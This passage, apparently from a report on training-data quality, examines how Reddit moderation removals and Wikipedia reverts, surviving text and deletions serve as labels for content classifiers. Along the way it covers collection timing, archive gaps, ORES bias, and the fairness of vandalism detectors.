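Payment could help if it bought more of moderators' time. Teams could leave fewer items undecided and have a second moderator check more decisions. They might also keep people who now quit because they can't spare the hours. Payment would do less to reduce conflict within the team, the other main reason for quitting, and could increase it if moderators had to compete for paid places.

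The method of payment would affect moderators' decisions. Moderators paid per action would earn more from obvious insults than from doubtful historical claims, because they could deal with twenty insults in the time it takes to check one claim. They could also earn more by taking unnecessary actions. Paying by the hour avoids both problems, but somebody would have to record the hours and decide which work counts.

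A company that paid moderators would probably also want a say in the standard they apply. If it imposed one set of guidelines, decisions might be more consistent across subreddits, which would suit a developer who wants to detect threats anywhere. But the removals would then show what the company prohibits, and a developer couldn't use them to learn what historians or home bakers accept. Barnoy's small comparison on AOL also suggested that moderators can be consistent without agreeing with the community.

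A developer could instead pay moderators separately for labels and leave their everyday work as it is. For example, three moderators could each judge the same 1,000 randomly chosen comments, with the thread in view and the option of answering "unsure". At two minutes per judgment, this would take 100 hours and cost $2,000 at $20 an hour. The sample would be tiny compared with a log of millions of actions, but it would include comments nobody had reported and show how often the moderators disagree. The developer could also ask separately whether each comment is harmful and whether it belongs in the subreddit. Moderators who didn't want to help train a model could decline and remain moderators.

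## What is missing because removed content is hidden

A developer who can't pay moderators for labels has to use data that outsiders can recover. Moderation logs are normally private, and the site replaces removed comments with placeholders, but anyone who copies a comment before a moderator hides it still has the text. Chandrasekharan et al. and Ye et al. both built their datasets this way.

### Copying comments before they disappear

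Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019), in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, describe three steps:

1. A program reads Reddit's public stream of new comments and saves each one with its ID, author and subreddit.
2. After 24 hours, the program looks up every ID again. If a moderator or bot has removed the comment, Reddit returns "[removed]" in place of the text and discards everything else except the ID.
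3. The program finds the same ID in its saved copy and recovers the original text.

After some cleaning, this produced over 3 million removed comments from 41,097 subreddits. The researchers then kept only the 100 subreddits with at least 5,000 removals, which excluded small subreddits altogether. The largest contributor was r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters that Reddit banned in 2020, with 184,168 comments, or 6.5% of the final collection.

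The method can't recover a comment that a bot removed before the program saved it, and it mislabels one that a moderator removed after the second check. Suppose people post 1,000 rule-breaking comments in the baking subreddit, and the collector's program saves comments one minute after they appear and checks them again after 24 hours. AutoModerator removes 400 of the comments within seconds because they contain listed words, so the program never saves them.

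| What happened to the comment | Comments | What the dataset holds |
|---|---|---|
| A bot removed it within seconds | 400 | No text |
| A moderator removed it before the second visit | 200 | The text, labeled "removed" |
| A moderator removed it after the second visit | 50 | The text, labeled "retained" |
| Nobody removed it | 350 | The text, labeled "retained" |

The dataset has the text of only 200 of the 650 removed comments, correctly labeled. If F(t) is the share of all eventual removals that have happened by time t after posting, then

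share recovered = F(second visit) − F(first copy)

which here is 0.923 − 0.615, or about 31%. Waiting a month before the second visit could add at most 8 percentage points, while saving comments instantly could add up to 62. The dataset also makes the moderation look more lenient than it was. Of the 600 comments the program saved, it labels a third as removed, although moderators and bots removed 65% of the original 1,000.

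The missing comments also differ from the others because all of them contained words on AutoModerator's list. If "muppet" is on the list and moderators restore only the friendly uses, a developer who later samples comments that are still up will find the word only in comments labeled acceptable. A classifier trained on that sample could learn to treat "muppet" as a sign that a comment is acceptable. This would do little harm in the baking subreddit, where AutoModerator would still catch the word, but it could matter on a site without the list.

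The 40% is invented, but bots do make a large share of real removals. They made 46% of removals (6,792 of 14,878) in the public logs that *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* examined, and 76% in Li and colleagues' private logs. Some bots don't act instantly, so these percentages are upper limits on what a collector would lose to instant removals. Late removals are probably a smaller problem, since Chandrasekharan and colleagues report that moderators act on most violating comments within 24 hours.

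A program that visits each comment twice can also miss reversed decisions. Suppose AutoModerator hides "Just buy a loaf, you muppet" immediately, a moderator approves it an hour later, and a second moderator removes it two days after that. If the program visits once before the approval and again before the second removal, it finds no text the first time and a visible comment the second, so the dataset shows neither removal. Edits can also mislead the dataset's users. If a commenter adds an insult an hour after posting and a moderator then removes the comment, the dataset will pair the harmless original text with the removal.

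Images are harder to recover than text. The main fields in Pushshift, a large archive of Reddit, hold a post's title, text and link, but not the picture the link leads to. If the picture disappears along with the post, a developer may have the title "My first sourdough" and a "removed" label, but no way to see why moderators removed the post.

### When the author deletes the post

Reddit uses different placeholders for removals and author deletions, but the same post can be both. *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion*, a blog post, counts 43% of r/AmItheAsshole's posts from a 2022 sample as deleted and 78% as removed. These add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the posts must count as both.

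The author's name also doesn't reliably show whether the author chose to withdraw a post. According to *reddit deletions 3*, an analysis by the same website, Reddit shows an author as deleted if they deleted either the post or their whole account. Someone who closes their account years later may therefore seem to have withdrawn a post they were happy with. An author may also delete a post because a moderator privately asked them to, which makes a moderation decision look like a personal one.

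Deletions are too common to ignore, particularly in communities where people write about their own lives. In r/relationship_advice, authors had deleted between 54% and 59% of posts in each of three samples, compared with about 20% in a group of technology subreddits. If a developer started with equal numbers of relationship and technology posts and dropped the deleted ones, technology posts would make up nearly two-thirds of the rest.

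### Pushshift and its gaps

Many researchers used Pushshift, which Jason Baumgartner created, instead of collecting data themselves. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes an archive of 652 million posts and 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to April 2019. More than 100 peer-reviewed papers had used the archive by late 2019.

*reddit deletions 3* found that Pushshift took up to 19 hours to capture posts in a 2018 set from r/Advice, and that authors had deleted 15% of the posts before Pushshift captured them. The archive records when each item was posted and when Pushshift retrieved it, so developers can calculate how long moderators and bots had to act before the capture.

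The archive also has gaps unrelated to moderation. Gaffney and Matias (2018), in *Caveat emptor, computational social science*, examined its first release, which Baumgartner had advertised as including every publicly available comment. They became suspicious when some subreddits seemed to have comments before they had any posts. Because Reddit numbers comments and posts in sequence, they could look for missing numbers. Up to February 2016, at most 0.043% of comments and 0.65% of posts were missing. By June 2017, about 36 million comments and 28 million posts were missing.

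Only small percentages of comments and posts were missing overall, but the gaps were concentrated in particular periods and communities. At least a fifth of the comments were missing in 78 subreddits, and at least a fifth of the posts were missing in 1,755. Baumgartner filled some of the gaps after hearing from the researchers, but older copies of the data may still have them.

Gaffney and Matias considered the gaps a high risk for studies of individual users' histories and a minimal one for most machine learning. Researchers studying hateful subreddits filled some of the gaps and found little change in their models' performance. These findings are less reassuring about removals, because the gaps did not include removed comments. When Baumgartner's program requested a removed comment, Reddit returned a placeholder, so the archive counted the comment as present even though its text was gone.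 Gaffney and Matias explicitly left that loss out of their assessment.

Open access to Pushshift ended in 2023. Baker and Kadiyala (2026) report in *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit* that Pushshift went offline after a dispute over Reddit's data terms and came back only for moderators, who can each search the data of their own community. The alternatives were slow for other researchers. Researchers from Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab write in Fast Company Middle East that Reddit left their request for data unanswered for months, until they found a personal contact at the company.

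The closure made the data harder to obtain legitimately, but unofficial copies still circulate. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) used files shared by torrent that run to December 2025.

### Published logs and live collection

Moderators in some communities publish their moderation logs by inviting an account called publicmodlogs onto their team. These logs solve the timing problem because they include the text of comments that a bot removed immediately. Samory used them because they also include approvals.

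But the communities choose to take part, and most of them are tiny. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* found 340 participating subreddits in October 2019. Half averaged about two or fewer users online at a time, while the busiest averaged almost 2,300. The study took at most the latest 500 log entries from each subreddit, which could cover three months in a quiet community but might cover only a few days in a busy one. The sample therefore overrepresents decisions from quiet communities. A developer could avoid this by collecting logs continuously, but the data would still come only from communities that chose to take part.

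Baker and Kadiyala presented another option at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. Their free software picks communities or users to follow, saves new posts as they appear, and revisits each post at regular intervals. Repeated visits can catch a removal on the third day, or a reversal, that a single check after 24 hours would miss. The software also records who is on the moderation team, so a researcher can see when a new team took over. In a three-day test that followed 1,807 users, its daily visits were off schedule by about 34 seconds on average.

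The software can't recover anything from before a researcher switched it on. It also doesn't solve the problem of instant removals. To save requests, it lets researchers assume that a new post has not yet been moderated, which is wrong for posts that a bot removes immediately.

Reddit limits each access key to 144,000 requests a day, so a researcher with one key must choose between checking posts often and following many of them. If each check takes one request, the researcher could check 144,000 posts once a day or 6,000 posts every hour. Hourly checks would show more reversals per post but cover far fewer posts.

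### Early and late copies in language-model training

The same timing affects a language model trained on Reddit text, even if its developer has no interest in moderation. A copy made late lacks most of what moderators removed, including insults and advertisements, but also jokes in serious subreddits and thank-you notes where moderators consider them clutter. Replies sometimes survive without the comment they answer, so a model might be trained on "That was uncalled for" with only a placeholder where the offending comment had been.

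A copy made before moderators act, by contrast, keeps the insult but not the decision to remove it, so the model learns to predict the insult like any other sentence. Votes can't replace the missing decision, because a comment saved within seconds of posting has had no time to receive any. A developer who kept only highly rated comments would discard almost everything in such a copy, including the good comments.

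Pushshift's Reddit archive mixes late and early collection. Baumgartner collected the first ten years all at once in 2015, long after moderators had removed most of what they were going to remove. Pushshift collected later material much sooner after it appeared. A model trained on the whole archive could therefore learn a rise in rudeness after 2015 that came only from the change in collection method. This resembles the era leak in Spangher and colleagues' data, where a text's date revealed its label.

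These effects follow from when the copies were made, and their size in a finished model is an open question. Measuring it would require training two otherwise identical models, one on early copies and the other on late copies of the same threads.

Developers who license Reddit's data have less choice about which copy to use. In May 2024 Reddit published a policy that bars licensees from using deleted posts or comments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024) reported that businesses must also agree not to archive content that users have deleted.

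It is less clear whether this covers removals by volunteer moderators. Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* quotes an announcement in which Reddit asks partners to respect users' deletions and "any content we remove for violating our Content Policy". That wording covers Reddit's own removals under its site-wide policy, but it doesn't obviously cover a comment that a baking subreddit's moderators removed for lacking a recipe.

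Pixel Envy also doubts that a company can remove a deleted post from a trained model. A developer can drop the post from the next training set, but a trained model doesn't store it as a separate entry that can be erased. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, but it is less settled how far this right applies to trained models. The right belongs to the person the data is about, so a moderator's removal of a post doesn't trigger it.

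### What users are told

Post authors often know little more about a removal than outsiders do. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, explain that Reddit did not automatically notify people when moderators removed their posts. A signed-in author could still see the removed post on their own profile, and might discover the removal only by noticing that the post was missing from the subreddit.

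The researchers sampled recent posts at random, waited at least three hours for moderators to act, and sent survey invitations to people whose posts had been removed. Of the 907 people whose answers they kept, 37% did not understand why moderators had removed their post, 29% expressed frustration, and 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Only about 8% of those invited responded, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to do so.

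An author who doesn't know about a removal can't appeal it, so a wrong removal stays in the record as an undisputed label.

Some moderators and bots do explain removals in public comments, and these stay readable after the original text has gone. Zhou and colleagues collected 11.8 million such explanations from 2021 to 2025 and sorted them by keyword. Bots had written 86% of them. The table shows the share of each group's explanations that gave each kind of reason. (Some explanations fitted none of them.)

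| Reason given | Bots | Shared team accounts | Individual moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account too new, unverified or low in karma | 55% | 18% | 15% |
| Formatting or structure | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| Against a rule or outside the subreddit's scope | 8% | 29% | 26% |
| Poor quality | 5% | 17% | 16% |
| Spam or scams | 3% | 8% | 18% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.5% | 7% | 4% |

Overall, half of the explanations concerned the author's account and about 1% concerned harmful or illegal content. If a developer trained a safety filter on explained removals without sorting them, the filter would mostly learn about new accounts.

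Harmful content may account for more than 1% of all removals, because moderators may prefer not to reply publicly to a threat, while bots can be set to explain every removal for low karma. Explained removals are also a small minority. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, puts removals at over 204 million posts in the first half of 2025, so five years of these explanations would equal less than 6% of the removals in those six months. Zhou and colleagues counted only public explanations that named the user, which leaves out private messages.

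More explanations would help users as well as developers. In Jhaver and colleagues' survey, people who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that explanations also influence the behavior of other users who see them. Developers would still need to know whether a moderator wrote an explanation or a bot attached it.

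### Whether to publish removed content

Outsiders can't judge whether moderators are fair without seeing the comments they remove. A list of 1,000 removals for "harassment" looks the same whether the comments were threats or complaints about the moderators. Publishing the removed comments also lets other researchers repeat a study or find its mistakes. Before releasing more than 2 million removed comments, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert discussed the ethics with colleagues and their university's review board, and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks if they took precautions.

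The objection is strongest for content that moderators removed to protect somebody, such as doxxing, which means publishing a person's private details without their consent. If a dataset includes a comment that gives someone's home address, it publishes the address again, to people who may never have visited the subreddit. Deleting the commenter's username doesn't protect the person whose address was posted.

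Commenters also have a claim over how their removed comments are used. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert left out comments that commenters had deleted themselves and did not link the rest to usernames. Both precautions are sensible but incomplete. Their program checked each comment after 24 hours, so it would miss a commenter's decision a week later to delete something a moderator had already removed. Anyone with an old copy of Pushshift could also search for a comment's exact wording and find the username.

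A commenter's silence is weak evidence of consent to publication, especially if they don't know their comment was removed. But some commenters would welcome publication because they think the moderators were wrong. Treating every removed comment as private protects moderators from scrutiny as well as users from embarrassment.

Baker and Kadiyala release their software without the content it collects. This respects Reddit's request not to share removed content, but two research teams using the software will collect different samples, so neither can check the other's results on the same comments. The software also doesn't give developers a free source of labels, since Reddit asks people not to train models on its data without permission.

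A reasonable compromise would be to publish moderation decisions more freely than the removed text. A community could release the time of each action, the rule cited, whether a bot or a person acted, and whether anyone reversed it. That would be enough to measure how often moderators disagree or how much they leave to bots. Researchers who need the text could apply to study it on a secure system that doesn't allow downloads, with addresses and other private details removed. Developers could test a classifier there without copying the comments. Training one would still carry some risk, because a model can memorize and repeat parts of its training text.

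## What Wikipedia reverts and surviving text measure

Developers who want labels from Wikipedia's edit history can easily get the text because the history is public. It is harder to decide which reverts are evidence of a bad edit and what it means when text stays.

### How a revert becomes a label

Most datasets rely on "identity reverts", edits that return a page exactly to an earlier version. A program finds them by computing a hash, a short code that depends on the text, for every version and looking for repeats. If versions 7 and 10 of a biography have the same hash, the edit that created version 10 was a revert, and the edits that created versions 8 and 9 get the label "reverted". *A Jury of Your Peers* (Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier work suggesting that this method catches 94% of revert activity. The method misses cases where an editor deletes a false date of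 birth but keeps the spelling corrections made in the same edit.

The method can also label good edits as bad. Suppose one person corrects the birthplace in version 8 and a vandal adds an insult in version 9. A patroller in a hurry restores version 7, which undoes both edits, and the correction gets the same label as the insult.

Researchers also disagree about which reverts to count. Most ignore people who undo their own edits. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) counts a revert only if it happens within 48 hours. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019) has no time limit but excludes reverts that were themselves reverted. If an editor removes a new date of birth after three days and nobody restores it, adding the date counts as a bad edit only under the second definition.

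### Why editors revert

An editor may revert a new date of birth because it is a joke, because it has no source, because two reliable sources disagree, or because the person who added it has no account. The editor can give a reason in the edit summary but doesn't have to.

Tran and colleagues studied Wikipedia contributors who use Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses. Wikipedia's editors particularly distrust these contributors, and the site tries to block their edits, but 11,363 reached the English Wikipedia between 2007 and 2018. One of the researchers reviewed 4,972 reverts of these edits and found no summary for 57.3% of them. Of the 2,124 summaries that gave a reason, 162 mentioned something connected with using Tor, such as the ban or a suspected false identity.

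The researchers also had four people judge a sample of edits without seeing who had made them or what happened to them afterward. This makes it possible to compare reverts with a judgment of the edit alone:

| Who made the edits | Share that other editors reverted | Share that the four judges considered damaging |
|---|---|---|
| Tor users | 41.1% | 29.9% |
| Other people without accounts | 30.3% | 27.9% |
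| People with accounts, first edit | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| People with accounts, later edits | 5.5% | 7.3% |

For first edits the two shares are almost equal, while for Tor users they differ by 11 percentage points. Distrust probably explains only part of that gap. Tor users often reverted other people, and editors undid 71% of those reverts, many of them in edit wars, where two sides keep undoing each other's work. Among edits that weren't themselves reverts, editors undid 36% of Tor edits and 35% of first edits. The judges also couldn't look anything up, so they may have missed false claims that sounded plausible. Even where the shares are almost equal, patrollers may not have reverted the same edits that the judges disliked.

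Reverts also depend on whose text an edit removes. Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues examined about 1.4 million edits by registered users of the English Wikipedia. For each edit, they counted the active editors who had lost words and would probably notice. Edits that affected more of these editors were more likely to be reverted, even after adjusting for the quality and experience of the person making the edit. Wikipedia discourages people from treating articles as their own property, but a model trained on reverts could learn to protect whatever active editors wrote.

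The same study found that contributors became more likely to have their work rejected as they gained experience. This seems to contradict the table's low revert rate for later edits, but both can be true if people whose first edits are rejected tend to leave and those who stay take on more contested work.

A developer can reduce the ambiguity by keeping only reverts whose summaries mention vandalism, as Anthropic's researchers did for their preference model. But that discards every revert without a summary.

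### ORES and feature injection

The developers of ORES, Wikipedia's edit-scoring service, wanted to separate the quality of an edit from patrollers' reactions to it. They built a tool called Wiki Labels that shows volunteers an edit but hides who made it. Volunteers then label whether the edit is damaging and whether it was made in good faith.

Some models need tens of thousands of labels, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that the training data therefore also includes edits by established editors, which ORES's developers assumed were not damaging. This is usually true, but it gives the model few examples of damage by established editors. ORES also uses information about the editor, such as account age, so it can learn to rate edits from old accounts as less likely to be damaging partly because of its developers' assumption.

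Tran and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Measured against their judges' opinions, ORES's scores had an AUC of 0.81 for edits by people without accounts but only 0.67 for edits by experienced registered users, so ORES was worst at finding bad edits by the users who seemed most trustworthy.

The ORES team used a test called feature injection to find out how much a score depends on the editor. The tester requests a score for an edit, changes one of the model's inputs, and requests the score again. In an example from Halfaker and Geiger, ORES gives an edit a 6.1% probability of being damaging if the editor is registered and 8.8% if not. The text is identical in both requests, so the difference comes entirely from the editor's status.

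The team ran this test on a large scale after users complained that ORES was biased against people without accounts. At the time, ORES used a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. When the team marked every edit in the test set as coming from an anonymous or newly registered editor, this model flagged nearly all of them as damaging. A model that combines many small decision trees could still distinguish good edits from bad ones. Both models used the same labels, so the choice of model had made a bias in the data much worse.

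Feature injection can't detect a bias in how a model treats the text itself. To detect a bias based on the editor's status, it has to compare scores between groups, because the AUC within a group can barely change even when status affects the scores. When Tran and colleagues set ORES to treat every edit as the work of a brand-new account, the AUC within each group changed by at most 0.01. Editors without accounts all have the same status, so changing that input moves their scores in roughly the same way and leaves their order intact.

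Volunteer patrollers on the Italian Wikipedia found a bias in how ORES treated text. They manually listed good edits that it had flagged and sorted them by theme. One theme was corrections to the verb "to have". ORES treated "ha" as a laugh, because English-speaking vandals often type it, but in Italian it means "has". The developers took "ha" off the Italian list of informal words.

On the Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer built PatruBOT, a bot that reverted every edit whose ORES score exceeded a threshold. The threshold was too low, and confused editors asked the ORES team why ORES didn't like their edits. Volunteers audited the bot's decisions and agreed that it should stop, and an administrator blocked its account. Its mistaken reverts remain in the page histories. Under Tran and colleagues' definition, a good edit that the bot reverted keeps the label "reverted" unless somebody reversed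 the bot.

### How a flag changes the label

Even when people make the final decision, ORES can influence it. The RCFilters feature puts colored flags on edits whose ORES scores pass thresholds for "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging". TeBlunthuis and colleagues used these thresholds to measure the effect of a flag.

Suppose the threshold is 0.50. Edits that score 0.49 and 0.51 are likely to be about equally good, but only the second gets a flag. The researchers took edits within 0.03 of each threshold and modeled how the revert rate rose with the score on either side. A sudden jump at the threshold is then an estimate of the flag's effect. They used data from 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. Their estimates for the English edition were:

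| Flag | Editors | Revert rate just below the threshold | Revert rate just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging" | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging" | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Without a flag, patrollers reverted edits by registered editors much less often than edits by unregistered ones with the same score. Bias in ORES can't easily explain this, because it overestimates the damage done by unregistered editors, so their edits should be slightly better than registered editors' edits at any given score. More likely, patrollers treated the lack of an account as a warning sign and overlooked similar edits by people with accounts. The flags brought those edits to their attention, and the gap shrank.

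Flags did not reduce every gap. Registered users without a profile page look like newcomers because the software shows their names in red. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, a flag raised their revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1%, compared with a rise from 4.0% to 7.4% for registered users with profile pages. At the "very likely damaging" threshold, the effect was also somewhat stronger for unregistered editors than for registered ones, although bots on some wikis also act on that threshold.

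Editors do not seem to have been unusually careless in making the additional reverts. TeBlunthuis and colleagues call a revert controversial if a third editor undoes it. For unregistered editors, the share of controversial reverts fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold. But a wrong revert counts as controversial only if somebody notices it and undoes it.

A registered editor's chance of being reverted could triple because an ORES score crossed an arbitrary threshold. Reverts from this period therefore partly reflect ORES's own predictions, and using them as labels to test ORES would overstate its accuracy.

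### Predicting reverts in 47 languages

Newer tools train directly on reverts, which are free and available in every language. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, collected 8.6 million edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022 and tested their models on about 1.1 million edits from the following week. In their system, language models score the text that an edit adds, changes or removes, and a second model combines those scores with other information, such as the size of the edit.

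The researchers first had to deal with edit wars. Suppose a vandal adds an insult, a patroller removes it, the vandal puts it back, and the patroller removes it again. A simple program would label the patroller's first edit as bad because the vandal reverted it. To avoid this, the researchers dropped every revert that the next edit undid. They also left out edits by bots, but a human edit that a bot had undone could still appear in the data as "reverted".

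Patrollers had reverted 28% of the anonymous edits in the training data, compared with 8% of all edits. A rule that predicts a revert for every anonymous edit and for no others has an AUC of 0.75, even though it ignores the text of the edits. To stop a model from learning this shortcut, the researchers trained one version only on anonymous edits, so that anonymity couldn't help it predict reverts.

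They measured the result with the disparate impact ratio:

DIR = P(model predicts a revert | editor is anonymous) / P(model predicts a revert | editor is registered)

If a model predicts reverts for 24% of anonymous edits and 3% of registered users' edits, the ratio is 8. The ratio for patrollers' actual reverts in the test data was 7.93. The table compares the models on the languages that ORES also covers, and all the new models in it use the text of the edit.

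| Model | AUC for all editors | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ORES | 0.84 | 20.02 |
| New model, trained only on anonymous edits | 0.79 | 2.06 |
| New model, trained on all edits but not told about the editor | 0.84 | 3.08 |
| New model, trained on all edits and told about the editor | 0.88 | 9.54 |

Trokhymovych and colleagues chose the last model, which was the most accurate overall and almost as good on anonymous edits as the version trained only on them. Its ratio was far closer to 7.93 than ORES's, but its most influential input was still whether the editor was anonymous. The model without editor information matched ORES's accuracy with a ratio of about 3, so better analysis of the text can replace much of what ORES gained from information about the editor.

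The researchers treat 7.93 as the target, which assumes that patrollers reverted the right share of each group's edits. TeBlunthuis and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that, as does the table from Tran and colleagues. On the English Wikipedia, editors reverted people without accounts 5.5 times as often as experienced registered users, but judges who couldn't see who made each edit found the anonymous edits damaging only 3.8 times as often. These figures come from earlier years and a single language, so 3.8 isn't the correct target for the new model. But they suggest that a model can match patrollers' reverts exactly and still be unfair to anonymous editors.

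A ratio of 1 would not necessarily be fair either. If anonymous editors do more damage, a model that flags both groups equally often must miss more bad edits by anonymous editors or wrongly flag more good ones by registered users. The ratio depends only on how often a model flags each group's edits, so a test of fairness also needs to check whether the flags are correct in each group.

### Checking reverts against an experienced editor

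Several of the same researchers later built a vandalism detector for Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. Mistakes there can spread widely because companies use the data. After a vandal changed the entry for Bulgaria in 2017, iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem got the pop song "Despacito". *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* explains how the detector turns edits into text so that one language model can judge both structured facts and written descriptions.

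In the project, cleaning the labels by dropping self-reverts and edit wars removed about 57.7% of the edits labeled "reverted". Some of these were probably real vandalism, since vandals also take part in edit wars. But a developer who counted every revert as one editor's rejection of another's bad edit would have overlooked that most of the labels came from self-reverts or edit wars.

The researchers also asked an experienced editor to label 1,000 edits "keep", "revert" or "not sure", and dropped the ones marked "not sure". On the remaining 755, the detector had an AUC of 0.93, about the same as when they tested it against reverts, and it again did better than ORES. This is good evidence that the detector learned more than patrollers' habits, but the labels are one person's opinion and the test left out the hardest cases. The editor was unsure about nearly a quarter of the sample, though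 borderline edits were more common in it than in ordinary patrolling because the researchers had drawn edits evenly from the whole range of scores.

The researchers estimate that patrollers using the detector could find 99% of vandalism by reviewing 29% of edits, compared with 55% using ORES. The detector's disparate impact ratio for anonymous editors was 4.43, compared with 5.69 for ORES. A version that used no information about the editor had a ratio of 2.07 but was less accurate.

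When the paper appeared in 2025, Wikidata still used ORES, and the new detector needed more testing and discussion with editors before deployment. The Wikimedia Foundation's servers had no graphics processors for running detection models, which ruled out most large language models. Wikipedia's tools are therefore much weaker than the best current AI systems, but some of them act without a person. The paper mentions one, Automoderator, which reverts edits whose scores pass a strict threshold.

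### How long text survives

Persistence is the usual evidence that an edit was good, but an edit can also persist because few people were checking. That may be why vandalism on Wikidata lasted more than twice as long in other languages as in English.

Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, rated authors by how much of their work survived later edits. When someone edits a page, the system checks how much of the previous authors' work is still there. It measures "text life", the share of an author's added words that remain, and "edit life", which also gives credit for deletions and rearrangements that later authors keep. Authors gain reputation when others preserve their work, especially when those others have a high reputation.

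*Assessing the Quality of Wikipedia Pages Using Edit Longevity and Contributor Centrality*, which appeared in 2012, uses a scale for edit life that runs from −1 to +1 and looks at the next ten versions by other authors. One can write it as

edit longevity = (d(before, later) − d(after, later)) / d(before, after)

where d is the amount of change between two versions. If somebody adds ten words and a later version keeps eight of them, changing nothing else, the result is (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.6. If the later version keeps all ten, it is +1, and if it keeps none, it is −1. An author whose paragraph others have polished therefore loses much less than one whose paragraph they threw out.

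In the French Wikipedia, later editors quickly undid 5.7% of edits by registered authors overall, but 23.9% of those by authors with a low reputation. Adler and de Alfaro also asked volunteers to judge short-lived contributions to the Italian edition. The volunteers were much more likely to judge a contribution poor if its author had a low reputation than if an equally short-lived one came from a high-reputation author. Quick removal is therefore stronger evidence of a bad edit when the author has a low reputation. An experienced author's good text may disappear in a rewrite, for example.

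Other researchers count different things. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, measure an edit's impact by how often people view the version it created. Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues count how many later edits each word survives, because somebody who edits a page has at least had an occasion to review it. They average the logarithm of this count over all the words in a contribution:

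word persistence = Σ log(later edits survived) / number of words

*TokTrack* (2017) made such measures easier to compute by tracking every word and piece of markup in the English Wikipedia through every version.

The same people can rank differently on surviving text than on reverts. For each edit, Tran and colleagues counted how many of the editor's words and pieces of markup survived each of the next seven edits, then added up the counts. Tor users averaged 547 per edit, compared with 282 for other people without accounts, although editors had reverted Tor users more often. The measure excludes edits that revert others, which leaves out much of the Tor users' worst behavior. It also increases with the amount of text, so a few long contributions can greatly raise the average.

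### A weak sentence and a good one

An invented example shows why the unit used to measure text survival matters. One editor adds the unsourced sentence "The village is famous for its friendly people" to an article that gets two views a day. The sentence is still there after three years and four edits. Another editor adds a carefully sourced casualty estimate to an article about a current war, which gets 10,000 views a day. The estimate survives 60 edits in 20 days, and the next edit replaces it with a newer estimate.

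| Measure | Friendly village | Casualty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Days survived | 1,095 | 20 |
| Views while it was there | 2,190 | 200,000 |
| Later edits survived | 4 | 60 |
| Logarithm of later edits | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Score if one counts only the next seven edits | 4 so far | 7 |

Measured in days, the weak sentence survives about 55 times as long. Measuring survival by page views or later edits reverses the ranking, because both reflect how many people had a chance to object.

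Counting views, however, can overrate false text. If a vandal adds a false death toll to the war article and it stays up for six hours, it will get about 2,500 views, more than the village sentence got in three years. Most readers never edit, so their views are little evidence of whether they believed the text. Counting how many later edits the text survives avoids this problem, since the false number would probably survive very few.

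Scoring a sentence by the number of later edits it survives still favors busy pages, where it might survive 60 edits in the time a quiet page gets four. Taking the logarithm of the count shrinks this advantage from a factor of 15 to a factor of 3. Counting only the next seven edits limits it further and keeps old text from scoring higher just because of its age.

One could instead calculate the chance of removal per edit. The casualty estimate survived 60 edits and was removed in the 61st, a rate of about 1.6%. The village sentence has a rate of zero, but four edits are too few to tell much. Even if each edit had a 50% chance of removing the sentence, it would survive all four about 6% of the time. A developer should treat such a sentence as unrated, like a Reddit comment that no moderator reviewed.

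None of these adjustments shows whether an editor who left the sentence unchanged had read it. Someone who fixes a comma at the top of an article may never see the last paragraph, as Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues acknowledge. Their finding about active editors also suggests that a sentence lasts longer if its author is still active and can defend it. The casualty estimate disappeared because newer information came out, not because it was wrong when somebody added it.

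*Can Who-Edits-What Predict Edit Survival?* (Yardım, Kristof and colleagues, 2018) models each edit as a game between an editor and a page. The edit's chance of survival depends on the editor's skill, the page's difficulty, and how well the two suit each other. The model doesn't use the text of the edits, but it predicted which ones would survive on Wikipedia better than methods that used only the editor's reputation. A developer could use such a model to give more credit to an edit that survives on a difficult page. But a page can be difficult because its standards are high or because its editors are stubborn, and the model's difficulty estimate doesn't separate the two.

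Developers who train language models on the latest copy of Wikipedia make none of these adjustments. In this example, they would train their model on the claim that the village is famous for its friendly people, but not on the original casualty estimate.

### Deleted articles

Editors can also decide that a subject should have no article. On the English Wikipedia, they often do so in a public discussion about whether the subject is "notable", which roughly means that independent, reliable sources have covered it in some depth. If an administrator then deletes the article, its text and history disappear from public view, but the discussion stays. A developer can therefore read the reasons for the deletion but not the article, whereas after a revert the text is usually still available and the reasons are not.

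In *Ms. Categorized*, Tripodi (2021) combined observations and interviews with data on deletion nominations and found that editors nominated women's biographies for deletion more often than men's, even when the women met the criteria for inclusion. Fewer than 19% of the biographies on the English Wikipedia were about women at the time.

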